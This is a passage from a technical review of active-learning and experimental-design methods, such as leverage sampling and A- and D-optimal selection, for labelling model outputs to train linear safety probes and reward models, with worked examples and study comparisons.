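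These labels were not actively selected, so the curves show how error falls with ordinary collection. They can still be used to estimate how much selection would help if it reduced the number of labels needed. If a rule made every label as useful as two unselected ones, then by the largest model's own fit, a team with 500 labels would cut its error from 0.20 to 0.14, while a team with 10,000 would cut it only from 0.069 to 0.064. Selection matters most to teams that can collect few labels, provided they can collect enough for the rule to work at all.

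Two features of the study limit how far these numbers apply to the clinicians' 500 reviews. First, the formula describes a probe that reads every layer and token. A linear probe on the last token suits leverage selection better and gets close to its minimum error with fewer labels. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the linear probe did better than the other probe up to about 9,100 labels. Second, the datasets consist of matched pairs, so each label applies to half of the examples. If only 2 per cent of the medical answers are unsafe, 500 random reviews will include about ten unsafe ones, and the error will probably fall more slowly.

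Using a larger model can also save labels. In one of Wu and Wei's examples, reaching an error of 0.13 takes an estimated 14,900 labels with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 with a 14-billion-parameter one. A team that can run the outputs through a larger model and probe that model's activations could halve its labelling without a selection rule.

### When one kind of conversation teaches another

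Whether selection can help depends largely on the kind of conversation, and an average learning curve doesn't show these differences. Checkervarty treats a curve as saturated once no further doubling of the training set adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. Four language models generated the training conversations from a description of the test conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations saturated at 110 to 170 examples, and probes for harmful replies at 110 to 350. Probes for instruction following needed 350 or more, and two of the four were still improving at 590, the largest size tried. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of the instruction probes by 0.08 to 0.21, but lowered that of the high-stakes probes by at most 0.024.

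To explain the gap, Checkervarty trained probes on three versions of each dataset: one kind of conversation alone, all kinds mixed, and all kinds except the one in the test. With only the tested kind, probes reached half of their gain after about 11 examples for instruction following and 7 for harmful replies and high-stakes situations. With the mixture, they needed about five times as many examples for instruction following, about twice as many for harmful replies, and about the same number for high-stakes situations. Without the tested kind, they still achieved 95 per cent of the gain for high-stakes situations, 90 per cent for harmful replies and two thirds for instruction following. The order of the three properties was the same on real conversations.

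These results give rough limits on how many labels a selection rule could save. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 per cent of the pool and the probe needs 11 examples of it to get halfway. If the probe learns nothing about that kind from the others, random selection would require about 1,100 labels, while a rule that found the 11 examples directly would require only 11. If the probe learns almost as much from the other kinds, a selection rule would save almost nothing.

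The team cannot use leverage scores to determine which case it is in. Checkervarty compared the directions that separate positive from negative examples in each kind of conversation. For all three properties, these directions were about equally perpendicular to one another, even though carry-over differed. A rule that uses only activations would therefore have little basis for treating the properties differently.

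A team can instead measure the carry-over on synthetic conversations with known labels. It trains a probe on one kind, scores it on the others, and takes the average AUROC, T. With K kinds, Checkervarty estimates that the mixture needs

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as the tested kind alone. For real instruction conversations K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the estimate is 5.1, and the measured figure is 4.7. Over individual kinds the estimate was less reliable. It came within a factor of two for 12 of 14 real sets and 8 of 13 synthetic ones.

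### Tests on reward models

A head-to-head test gives each selection rule the same number of labels and compares the resulting models. Most such tests concern reward models, for which large sets of preference comparisons already exist.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. In each round, they used each rule to select between 125 and 1,000 of 20,000 candidate pairs for labeling, then retrained a small neural network as the reward model. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. They measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, both with and without information from earlier batches. The paper presents these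 results as learning curves and does not convert them into a number of labels saved.

Zhao and Jun used comparisons from the same source, but with the original human labels. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model frozen and trained only a linear reward model on its activations, collecting labels 50 at a time. They ran each rule 50 times with different splits of the data. Their greedy rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than all five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling, also called entropy sampling, started slowly but eventually reached a similar accuracy. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled.

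Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to the D-optimal rule's failure to use the labels it collects, but their formula for the rule includes p(1 − p) at the current estimates, which depend on those labels. More likely, the rule stalls because it keeps choosing pairs with a clear winner. D-optimal selection may have kept its advantage in the experiments by Shen and colleagues because the network's features changed in every round, so well-measured directions did not stay well measured. The automatic annotator may also have made the labels more predictable. Neither paper varied these factors separately.

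The accuracy gains did not lead to much better choices of response. Zhao and Jun had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule scored higher than all five alternatives at three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Uncertainty sampling did far worse on a synthetic pool that Zhao and Jun designed, with 100 pairs in 15 dimensions. Sixty pairs had large reward differences. The other 40 had small differences, and nearly all of them lay in the same few directions. The measure was the share of pairs whose estimated winner was clear relative to its uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the 40 close pairs, so it measured other directions poorly and left the winners of many easy pairs uncertain. A rule that nearly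 matches the best one on one pool can therefore fail on a pool with different geometry.

Disagreement between annotators limits what any selection rule can gain on the Anthropic data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, linear probes trained on 500 labelled pairs, without a selection rule, matched 57 to 62 per cent of the human labels. Two annotators agree on about 63 per cent of these comparisons, and the paper treats that figure as an approximate ceiling on accuracy.

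The actual ceiling may be higher, because a probe can learn the majority view, while a single annotator sometimes disagrees with it. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When this agreement rate averages 63 per cent, a perfect predictor of the majority view can match at most about 75 per cent of individual labels. Better selection could therefore add at most 13 to 18 percentage points, and a linear probe may not achieve all of that gain.

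### A test on the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Labeling its training data is especially laborious because someone has to check the steps one by one. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a pool of 100,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Their model had many small classifiers on top of a shared network. They had a language model, QwQ-32B, label a solution if the classifiers' average confidence in some step was low or if the classifiers disagreed about it.

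With half the labels, the model scored 0.673 at finding the first wrong step, the same as a model trained on the whole pool. It beat a model trained on the same number of randomly selected labels by 3.3 per cent. With 62.5 per cent of the labels, it scored 0.680.

Two details probably make the rule look slightly better than it is. The thresholds for low confidence and disagreement were the best of 12 combinations on the same benchmark used for the reported scores, although most of the other combinations also beat random selection. The random baseline is the full training run stopped partway, not a separate run planned for the smaller budget.

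Duan and colleagues also filtered a pool of more than a million solutions and beat one earlier model at 20 per cent of its labelling cost and another at 6 per cent. These comparisons are weak evidence about selection, because the earlier models used different and more expensive labelling methods.

### Tests on the trained language model

Developers usually collect preferences to change a language model's behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, by training the language model, called the policy, to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. A selection rule that improves a reward model may not improve the policy, so several tests measure the policy directly.

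Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for this purpose. They choose the sampling probabilities that minimize

tr(I Σ^-1)

where Σ is the average of zz' over the sampled pairs, with z the feature difference in the linear case, and I measures how strongly each direction of the coefficients affects the policy. This is A-optimality with weights on the directions. The pool-prediction criterion has the same form, with X'X in place of I. Han and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one is proportional to this trace divided by the number of labels, up to constants. The criterion depends on the unknown true coefficients, but they substitute the starting model's coefficients, so the team can choose every pair in a single batch before any labelling.

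In simulations with 200 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and 12 features, the criterion left a gap 4 to 44 per cent smaller than that of Dope, a published design method for accurate rankings. The gap was 58 to 61 per cent smaller than that of ActiveDPO, which is meant for repeated rounds of selection but was limited to a single batch here. The gap is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these percentages are also roughly the share of labels saved.

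The simulated raters followed the assumed model exactly. Tests on actual language models also favoured the criterion, but their results are harder to express as a number of labels saved. With 175 labelled comparisons of film reviews, a GPT-2 model reached a better trade-off between positive sentiment and staying close to the starting model. With comparisons from the Anthropic data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won more often when judged by GPT-4.1. That test used labels for 50 and 60 per cent of a pool of 160,800 pairs, a far larger share than a team that can review one answer in 200 could label.

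The largest reported saving comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models in 12 families, chose one pair, and had a language model judge it. In the best case, their two new rules for choosing the pair matched or beat fixed recipes for building preference data while using one sixth as much labelled data. The fixed recipes differ from random selection because one has the judge rate four responses per prompt and another has it rate all 30.

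Both new rules look for pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. Such pairs have little Fisher information because their labels are predictable. They may still be useful because a policy learns from the contrast between a good response and a bad one, whether or not the label was a surprise. One of the fixed recipes in the comparison uses no judge. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better, but it worked well only with DPO.

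The new rules also did best on a reward-model benchmark, which is harder to reconcile with the information argument. Perhaps the judge made fewer mistakes when the responses were far apart. Either way, if the aim is to fit a probe, clinicians should not spend time comparing two answers when one is obviously worse.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection when the model generates new responses throughout DPO training. The active rule picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs for which the model's own implied rewards differ most. It was tested on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with judges ranging from a weak reward model to the GPT-5 family. Random pairs usually did as well or better on win rate, the share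 of comparisons that the trained model wins against its starting version. The active rule also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

The exception was Gemma-2B, the most fragile model. Training it for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, with very large differences between runs. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. Active selection seems to have prevented occasional collapses in accuracy without making labels more useful in general.

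The extra computing time would matter little to a team that pays clinicians by the hour. The null result is more important, but it applies to only one rule, which is not designed to cover all directions as leverage sampling is.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ in who supplied the labels and in what counted as success.

| Test | Labels from | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
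| Shen and colleagues | A reward model | Six other rules | Ranking of responses | D-optimal selection best; no figure for labels saved |
| Zhao and Jun | People | Five other rules, including random | Held-out preferences | Greedy rule best; D-optimal selection good only early |
| Duan and colleagues | A language model | Random selection | Finding the first wrong step | Full-pool score with half the labels |
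| Han and colleagues, simulations | Simulated raters | Two published rules | Trained policy | Gap 4–44% and 58–61% smaller |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Fixed recipes | Trained policy and reward model | Similar or better with as little as one sixth of the data |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and language models | Random pairs | Trained policy | No consistent gain |

The most plausible reason that Melikidze and colleagues found a large gain and Oh and colleagues found none is that their pools differed. Both favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. But Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 different models, which vary widely, whereas Oh and colleagues chose among one model's responses to the same prompt, which tend to resemble each other. If most pairs in a pool are about equally useful, a selection rule can improve little on random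 choice. Oh and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the model's own responses are already good training material, so random pairs suffice. The team with the medical answers has outputs from a single model but many different questions, so the variety in its pool is somewhere in between.

A varied pool helps only if its examples are relevant. In Checkervarty's study, one generator was given only the definition of instruction following, and probes trained on its examples got worse as more were added. AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. A rule that selects unusual rows could well favour such examples.

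The quality of the features affects some rules more than others. D-optimal and leverage rules work directly on the features, whereas uncertainty sampling uses only the model's predictions. Shen and colleagues suspect that their D-optimal rules succeeded because the embeddings were already nearly linear in the reward, and they list dependence on good embeddings as a limitation. Embedding quality can therefore probably determine which rule performs best, but they did not show this. D-optimal selection performed best on all three of their base models, so we cannot tell from these experiments how poor the features must be before another rule does better.

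Training a language model to be helpful can make its activations less useful for predicting preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* examined preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained model, the average activations of preferred and rejected responses were clearly different, but after alignment training the difference was much smaller or absent. A team whose reviewers have unusual standards might therefore do better with activations from the pretrained version, since choosing different outputs to label can't recover information that the activations lack.

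Batch size matters for rules that update as labels arrive. Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal selection improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, but the other rules showed no clear trend. ActiveDPO may have done poorly in Han and colleagues' simulations partly because it had only one batch. A team that must send out all 500 reviews at once should choose a rule designed for that, such as leverage sampling or Han and colleagues' criterion, and should not expect the gains reported for rules that update every 50 labels.

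The choice of measure can also hide a real gain or suggest a false one. A measure that counts every held-out pair equally favours selection rules that resolve close calls. The win rate can overstate a gain. Oh and colleagues found that models won more than 90 per cent of comparisons, according to a weak judge, while losing over 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks.

For leverage sampling, the most serious problem is that the tests average results over the whole pool. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of the answers were rare, leverage sampling helped only with the rare ones, so a test that reported only average accuracy would have shown no benefit. None of the head-to-head tests reports results for rare kinds separately, so a null result in them would not rule out a gain on rare kinds, which is the main reason a team would use leverage.

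### Leverage selection on safety probes

None of these studies tests leverage or A-optimal selection on a safety probe trained on human judgements, so they give no estimate of what percentage of its 500 reviews the medical team could avoid.

The closest test is a comparison by Zhao and Jun. One of their five alternatives always queries the pair with the largest z'H^-1 z, where H is the information collected so far. This quantity is the pair's leverage score relative to the pairs already labeled. The test used human labels and a linear model on frozen activations, as a safety probe would, and this greedy rule did better. But the labels were preferences between responses, not judgments of safety. The rule also took the highest scores instead of drawing at random and weighting the results, so its performance is weak evidence about the version of leverage sampling that has a worst-case guarantee.

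Han and colleagues come closest to testing A-optimality. Their method draws pairs at random from an optimized distribution, and the Anthropic comparisons have human labels. But they measured the behaviour of a retrained language model, which depends on much more than the accuracy of a linear fit.

A team can run the missing test on its own pool without using clinician time if it chooses a related property that can be labelled automatically, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor. To imitate human inconsistency, the team can flip labels at random until two noisy copies disagree about as often as two clinicians do. It then draws 500 outputs by leverage, fits the probe, and records the error overall and on rare kinds of answer. After 50 repetitions, it does the same with uniform draws, increasing the number of outputs until the errors match. If uniform sampling needs 700 labels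 to match the error on rare answers, leverage saves 200 labels, or 29 per cent, for that property and measure. The saving for clinicians' safety judgements could be different, particularly if safety depends on directions in the activations that the substitute property does not use.

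## What the guarantees assume, and how ordinary data break them

Flipping labels at random, as in the trial above, makes every output equally hard to judge. Clinicians' real errors may vary with the activations, and if so, a saving measured under the simpler conditions could shrink or disappear. How much still holds depends on the claim and on which assumption fails. All the failures in this section can happen with ordinary data, even when no model deliberately influences the selection.

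### Three claims with different requirements

The relative-error guarantee for leverage sampling compares the weighted fit with the fit to a fully labelled pool. It assumes that each output's label is fixed before sampling begins, even if nobody has seen it yet, so the only randomness is in which outputs the team chooses to label. The rows can be near-copies of each other or turns in one conversation, and the labels can follow any pattern.

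The variance formulas treat the labels as random. As before, they require a linear true relationship and independent noise with equal variance, but they don't require the normality assumption that Li and Meng add. The rows can again be fixed in advance.

A claim about next month's answers needs something more, because neither the guarantee nor the formulas say anything about outputs outside the pool.

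| Claim | Needs | Does not need |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted fit's squared error over the pool is within a factor 1 + ε of the fully labelled fit's | Rows and labels fixed before the draw; random draws with known probabilities; inverse-probability weights; enough labels | A linear truth; equal noise; independent rows |
| The coefficients and predictions have the variance that the formulas give | A linear truth; independent noise of equal variance; enough labels to cover every direction | Independent rows |
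| The probe will do as well on future outputs as on the pool | A pool that resembles those outputs and contains enough independent observations | A linear truth; equal noise |

It is easy to assume that dependent rows undermine all three claims, but they affect only the last one.

*Minimax experimental design* (Dereziński, 2019) describes the first two rows of the table as separate traditions. Statisticians assume the labels are a linear function plus noise and look for the unbiased estimator with the smallest error, while computer scientists assume arbitrary fixed labels and look for a good approximation to the fit on fully labeled data. The paper connects the two by letting the labels come from any unknown distribution. Volume sampling, which draws whole sets of rows jointly, then helps give an unbiased estimator with strong bounds on its variance. A team can therefore get some control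 over variance without assuming a linear truth, but only if it selects rows at random.

### When unusual outputs are harder to judge

An answer about a rare condition may have high leverage and also divide the clinicians. If the noise variance of output i is σ_i², the leading prediction variance summed over the pool becomes

(1/m) Σ h_i σ_i² / π_i

We return to the earlier pool of 99,000 common and 1,000 rare answers, with 50 columns for each kind and 500 draws. We assume the clinicians' noise has three times the standard deviation on rare answers, so its variance is 9σ² on rare answers and σ² on common ones. The table gives variances in multiples of σ².

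| Probabilities | Draws: rare | Variance: common answer | Variance: rare answer | Pool average | Pool average if noise were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 0.10 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Square root of leverage | 46 | 0.11 | 9.9 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Leverage | 250 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Square root of leverage times noise | 116 | 0.13 | 3.9 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

As before, the leading formula flatters the first two rules, since 5 or 46 draws can't determine 50 coefficients.

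When noise varies across outputs, uniform and leverage sampling no longer give the same average prediction variance. Leverage sampling gives d/m times the plain average of the noise variances, while uniform sampling gives d/m times an average that weights each output by its leverage. Noise that rises with leverage therefore favours leverage sampling. If the common, low-leverage answers were the noisy ones instead, uniform sampling would have the lower variance, at 1.00 against 1.78.

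The last row of the table follows a rule from Kolossov and colleagues. Among weighted schemes, the best probabilities for prediction are proportional to the standard deviation of the noise times the square root of leverage. When the noise is equal across outputs, this is the ordinary square-root rule. But the team has to know the noise before it selects outputs to label.

Unequal noise does more harm to fixed sets, because A-optimal and D-optimal rules assume that every label is equally reliable. Under equal noise, a label on a row seven times as long as another, in the same direction, carries 49 times as much information. If the standard deviation of the longer row's noise is also seven times as large, the two labels carry the same information, and the rule selects harder cases with no gain in precision.

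The team can check whether label noise differs with leverage by having a second clinician independently grade 30 low-leverage and 30 high-leverage outputs. Half the average squared difference between the two clinicians' grades estimates the noise variance in each group. With 30 pairs and roughly normal noise, each estimate has a standard error of about 26 per cent, which is precise enough to detect a ninefold difference between the groups. This check won't detect errors that both clinicians share.

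### Garbled outputs and missing judgements

Some unusual outputs aren't worth a clinician's time, such as those that hit the length limit mid-sentence or repeat a phrase until they end. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 outputs are garbled like this and account for 20 of the 100 directions on their own. They then have 20 of the 100 units of leverage, so leverage sampling would assign about 100 of the 500 reviews to 0.2 per cent of the pool. The square-root rule would assign them about 11.

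The guarantee still holds, because the garbled outputs belong to the pool and the probe has to fit them too. If the probe will never need to score such outputs, the team should remove them from the pool before computing leverage scores. If it will, a simple automatic check for truncation can probably label most of them.

Clinicians can also skip garbled outputs or answer "cannot judge". The probability that such an output gets a label is then lower than its recorded selection probability. If clinicians skip 60 per cent of the garbled outputs, the weight of each one they grade should be 2.5 times its recorded value. This correction works only if the skipped outputs resemble the graded ones, which is doubtful.

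Before paying for reviews, the team can check for this problem by reading the 50 outputs with the highest scores and calculating the share of total leverage in the top 1 per cent of rows. After the reviews arrive, a skip rate that rises with leverage is a warning sign.

### Reviewers who know why they are reading an answer

The guarantees assume that selecting an answer for review does not change its label. Suppose clinicians would call 10 per cent of rare answers unsafe if they read them blind, but 20 per cent if they knew that software had flagged the answers as unusual. A probe trained on labels from the clinicians who knew will learn the 20 per cent rate for all 1,000 rare answers, including those nobody reviewed. More reviews of this kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

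Hiding the leverage scores from reviewers, as recommended earlier, removes the most obvious cause but may not remove the effect entirely. In the two-kind pool, half of a leverage sample comes from 1 per cent of the answers, and an experienced clinician may notice that the batch is odd. Graders may also judge an answer relative to the ones they have just read. Its label then depends on the rest of the sample, but the guarantee assumes that each answer has a fixed label.

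The team can detect either effect by placing the same control answers in a leverage batch and a uniformly drawn batch, and assigning clinicians to batches at random. If the average grade of the control answers differs between the batches by more than chance would explain, the selection is affecting the judgements.

### Many rows from one conversation

Suppose the 100,000 answers come from 5,000 conversations of 20 answers each. This grouping doesn't affect claims about the pool itself, but the pool contains less evidence about new conversations than its size suggests, because a patient's unusual history or a misleading first question can affect all 20 answers in a conversation.

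Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the probe's errors within a conversation. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the pool is equivalent to about 15,000 independent answers for estimating the probe's average error on new conversations.

The labelled sample can lose information in the same way. Five hundred answers drawn uniformly from 5,000 conversations mostly come from different conversations, but leverage sampling may select several answers from each unusual conversation. If it selected five from each of 100 conversations, the design effect would be 2.2, and the 500 labels would carry about as much information as 227 independent labels.

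Leverage sampling partly protects against dependence between rows. Twenty nearly identical rows share the leverage of their common direction, so together they get few extra draws. But rows from one conversation may differ and still have related label errors, which leverage scores don't measure.

A team can check for dependence among answers from the same conversation by running cross-validation twice, once holding out random answers and once holding out whole conversations. If the error is much higher when whole conversations are held out, the probe has learned things that don't carry over to new conversations.

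A pool can also fail to represent future data because the questions or the model have changed. The team can check for this without clinicians by training a classifier to tell pool rows from newly recorded rows and testing it on rows it has not seen. An AUROC near 0.5 means this classifier could not distinguish the two sets. A high AUROC shows that the rows have changed, though the change may not matter to the probe. No check on the rows can detect a change in the standards clinicians apply.

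### How selection can enlarge the error of a wrong model

Misspecification is the part of the labels that no linear function of the rows can reproduce. It is harder to deal with because every linear probe has some. Suppose a probe has one column, x, and no intercept. In 98 per cent of the pool x is 1 or −1, and in the other 2 per cent it is 7 or −7, with positive and negative values equally common in each group. Clinicians grade safe answers +1 and unsafe ones −1, and an answer is safe exactly when x is positive. The grade jumps at zero and is flat on either side, so no straight line can match it.

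Least squares on all the labels gives a slope of 0.57 and a mean squared error of 0.36. The 500 answers with the highest leverage all have x = 7 or x = −7. A line fitted to them has a slope of 1/7, or 0.14, and a mean squared error over the pool of 0.72, twice as high. Adding more labels doesn't help if they all come from the extremes. The line fits the 500 selected labels perfectly, so the team can't detect the problem from the training data.

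Leverage sampling draws half of its reviews from the extremes in this pool. With inverse-probability weights, the slope approaches 0.57 as labels accumulate. Without them it approaches 0.16, and the error approaches 0.69. (All these lines still separate safe answers from unsafe ones. With several columns, errors of this kind can change the ranking as well as the scores.)

Kolossov and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two sources of error. It covers unweighted least squares with normally distributed rows and labels that depend on a single direction, when the selection uses that direction exactly. With δ labels per column and δ above 1, the excess error is

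(slope on the full population − slope on the selected rows)² + (residual variance on the selected rows) / (δ − 1)

The second term falls as the team buys more labels. The first doesn't, and a selection rule can make it larger or smaller.

When the team has drawn its sample at random with known probabilities, it can check the linear model by comparing the weighted and unweighted fits. If the model is right, both fits estimate the same coefficients, even if noise is unequal, so a difference larger than sampling error, such as 0.57 against 0.16, is a sign of misspecification. A fixed set doesn't allow this check, but the team can instead group its uniformly drawn test outputs by leverage or predicted score and average the signed errors within each group. Averages well away from zero show where the linear model is wrong.

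### Spreading the sample to limit the bias

*LowCon* is a selection method designed for misspecified linear models. Meng, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *LowCon*, assume that the labels are a linear function plus an unknown function of the row, whose size is at most α times the row's length. For an unweighted fit to a set S, the expected squared error of the coefficients has two parts, the usual variance and the squared bias:

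σ² · tr[(X_S'X_S)^-1] + ‖(X_S'X_S)^-1 X_S'f‖²

Here f lists the values of the unknown function on the selected rows. A-optimality minimizes the first part and ignores the second. The squared bias is at most

α² · tr(X_S'X_S) / λ_min

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of X_S'X_S, the amount of information in the least covered direction. If the selection barely covers one direction, this bound can be arbitrarily large. It reaches its minimum, α²d, when the selected rows cover all directions equally.

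To get close to that minimum, LowCon scales the columns and generates an orthogonal Latin hypercube, an artificial design with low correlations between columns. The design divides each column's range into m slices and places one point in each slice. LowCon then selects the pool row nearest to each design point. Each column's range excludes the outer 1 per cent at each end, because pool rows near the edges may be far from any design point.

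In simulations with 10 and 20 columns, LowCon estimated the coefficients better than uniform sampling in every setting, whether or not the linear model was correct. Unweighted leverage sampling and a rule that takes the extreme values of each column did well when the model was correct, but were sometimes worse than uniform sampling when it was wrong. Weighted leverage sampling was better than uniform sampling in most cases. LowCon also predicted the sand content of African soils well from five features.

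It is less promising for probes. The theory requires every design point to have a close neighbour in the pool, and with 100 columns even 100,000 rows leave nearly all of the space empty. The bound also concerns balance between directions, so with only one column every selection reaches the minimum, and the bound can't distinguish the good selections from the bad ones in the example above.

### Best on average over departures from linearity

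*Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification* (Kong, Yang and Zhong, 2026) introduces Expected Loss Optimal Selection (ELOS), which averages over possible departures from linearity instead of guarding against the worst one. The method chooses a fixed set S and fits ordinary least squares to it without weights. The labels are Xβ + f + noise, where f is the departure from linearity and has mean square τ². Because β can absorb any linear part of f, f is orthogonal to every column of X.

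With f = 0, the expected squared error of the fit over the pool's labels is

σ² · (n − 2d + Ψ), where Ψ = tr[X'X (X_S'X_S)^-1]

Ψ is the pool-prediction criterion, summed over the pool in units of σ². The n comes from noise in the labels, and the −2d arises because the selected labels are also used in the fit.

When f is not zero, the expected error depends on f, which nobody knows before labelling. Kong and colleagues therefore average over every direction that f could take, treating all of them as equally likely. The average is

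(σ² + τ²n/(n − d)) · (n − 2d + Ψ)

Misspecification multiplies the whole expression by a constant, so the set with the smallest Ψ is still the best. The team can find a good set from the rows alone, without knowing σ or τ.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because it mostly shows that misspecification is harmless to the rule when it looks like noise. With 100,000 outputs, a departure in a random direction is almost indistinguishable from independent noise, since it shifts one answer up and a nearly identical one down. Real departures, such as a threshold or an interaction between two features, shift similar answers in similar ways.

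ELOS searches for a good set by starting from rows with extreme values and repeatedly swapping selected rows for better ones. Kong and colleagues tested it on simulated pools with 16 columns and on two real datasets. One came from chemical sensors and had 4.2 million rows and 15 columns, including the intercept. The other described 515,345 songs by 90 acoustic features plus an intercept. The table gives the excess squared error as a percentage of the fully labelled fit's error. Its simulated results are from pools of 100,000 rows with a moderate departure (τ = 3 in their notation).

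| Pool | Labels | Uniform | Leverage | Column extremes | LowCon | ELOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, heavy tails | 100 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Simulated, heavy tails | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Simulated, normal | 100 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 13.3 | 18.4 | 7.1 |
| Simulated, normal | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Sensors | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
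| Sensors | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.98 | – | 0.17 |
| Songs | 1,000 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 13.6 | 0.83 |
| Songs | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.17 | – | 0.15 |

Uniform and leverage sampling are nearly tied in most rows, at about d/m, as the variance formula predicts. d/m is 1.5 per cent for 1,000 sensor readings and 9.1 per cent for 1,000 songs. ELOS is far better than both. It does better with 1,000 songs than uniform sampling does with 10,000, a reduction of at least 90 per cent in labels. On the sensor data, uniform sampling would need about 2,200 labels to match ELOS with 1,000.

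Wang and colleagues' relaxed A-optimal method did much worse than ELOS in the simulations, with an excess of 13 per cent for 100 labels in the heavy-tailed pool. But Kong and colleagues stopped its optimization after 20 steps, before it converged, so the comparison is not a fair test of the method.

Kong and colleagues used real rows but generated the labels by fitting a linear model to the full data and adding randomly shuffled residuals to the fitted values. They acknowledge that this may understate structured misspecification. It actually removes the misspecification, because the new labels have a linear mean and noise unrelated to the row. The sensor and song results therefore show how much ELOS gains on realistic rows when the linear model is right.

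The main simulation is also an easier test than it looks, because its departure from the assumed model behaves much like extra noise. The departure is the sine of the row's squared length, which passes through many full cycles across the pool.

Another experiment used more structured departures and compared ELOS with a coreset method, which needs labels to build its subset, so a team with unlabelled outputs cannot use it. ELOS had lower errors for the sine, an interaction between two columns, and a smooth function of the row's length. This last function is nearly constant on the simulated rows, so the intercept can absorb most of it.

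The fourth departure added 3 to the label whenever the first column exceeded 1. With a pool of a million rows, increasing the labels from 100 to 1,000 reduced the excess error of ELOS only from 46 to 39 per cent, while that of the coreset method fell from 16 to 8 per cent. Kong and colleagues suggest that the coreset method did better because it could adapt to the labels. The one-column example points to another cause, because ELOS tends to select extreme rows and then fits them without weights. A larger pool contains more extreme rows, and with 1,000 labels ELOS did worse on a million rows than on 100,000, where its excess error was 27 per cent. The experiment did not include uniform sampling, whose excess error would keep falling roughly in proportion to 1/m.

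A safety judgement could easily have a threshold, since a dose may be acceptable up to some limit and dangerous above it. If the activations encode the dose roughly linearly, the clinicians' labels will follow a step function of the activations.

### Whether unbiased weighting is always the right aim

Kolossov and colleagues show that always keeping inverse-probability weights can be very wasteful, even though these failures seem to argue for it. They assume independently drawn rows and judge each method by its error on new data from the same distribution.

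In one of their examples, the linear model is correct and the data have a single column, with absolute values between 1 and 10 and a density proportional to 1/x⁴, so large values are rare. When the labelling budget is a tiny fraction of the pool, the best weighted scheme estimates the slope with a variance of about 0.30σ²/m. Labelling the rows with the largest absolute values and fitting without weights gives about 0.01σ²/m, roughly 30 times lower. Widening the range of values can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The weights increase the variance because they reduce the influence of the rows that carry the most information.

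They also prove more generally that, under broad conditions, when the subsample is below some fraction of the pool, there is always a biased scheme that beats the best unbiased one. The proof makes only a small change to the weights, so it doesn't show that dropping them altogether is best.

Both results require the model's errors to average zero at every row, that is, the model must be correctly specified. The one-column example violates this condition, and the weights halve the error in that case.

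Whether to use weights therefore depends on the labeling budget as well as the model. With 100 columns and 500 labels, weighted leverage sampling has an average prediction variance of 0.20σ². If an unweighted set cut that to 0.05σ², it would give better predictions as long as its squared bias stayed below 0.15σ². With 5,000 labels, both variances would be a tenth as large and the squared bias would have to stay below 0.015σ², so weights become more valuable as the budget grows.

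In an experiment that resembles probe training, Kolossov and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to detect cars in 34,345 street images, using 2,048 activations from an image network. They used a preliminary model, trained on about 1,500 other labelled images, to find images whose labels were uncertain, and favoured those in the selection. Unweighted training often gave a lower test error than weighted training. With at least 40 per cent of the pool labelled, unweighted training also did better than training on every label. Below 30 per cent, a mild preference for uncertain images did much better than a strong one.

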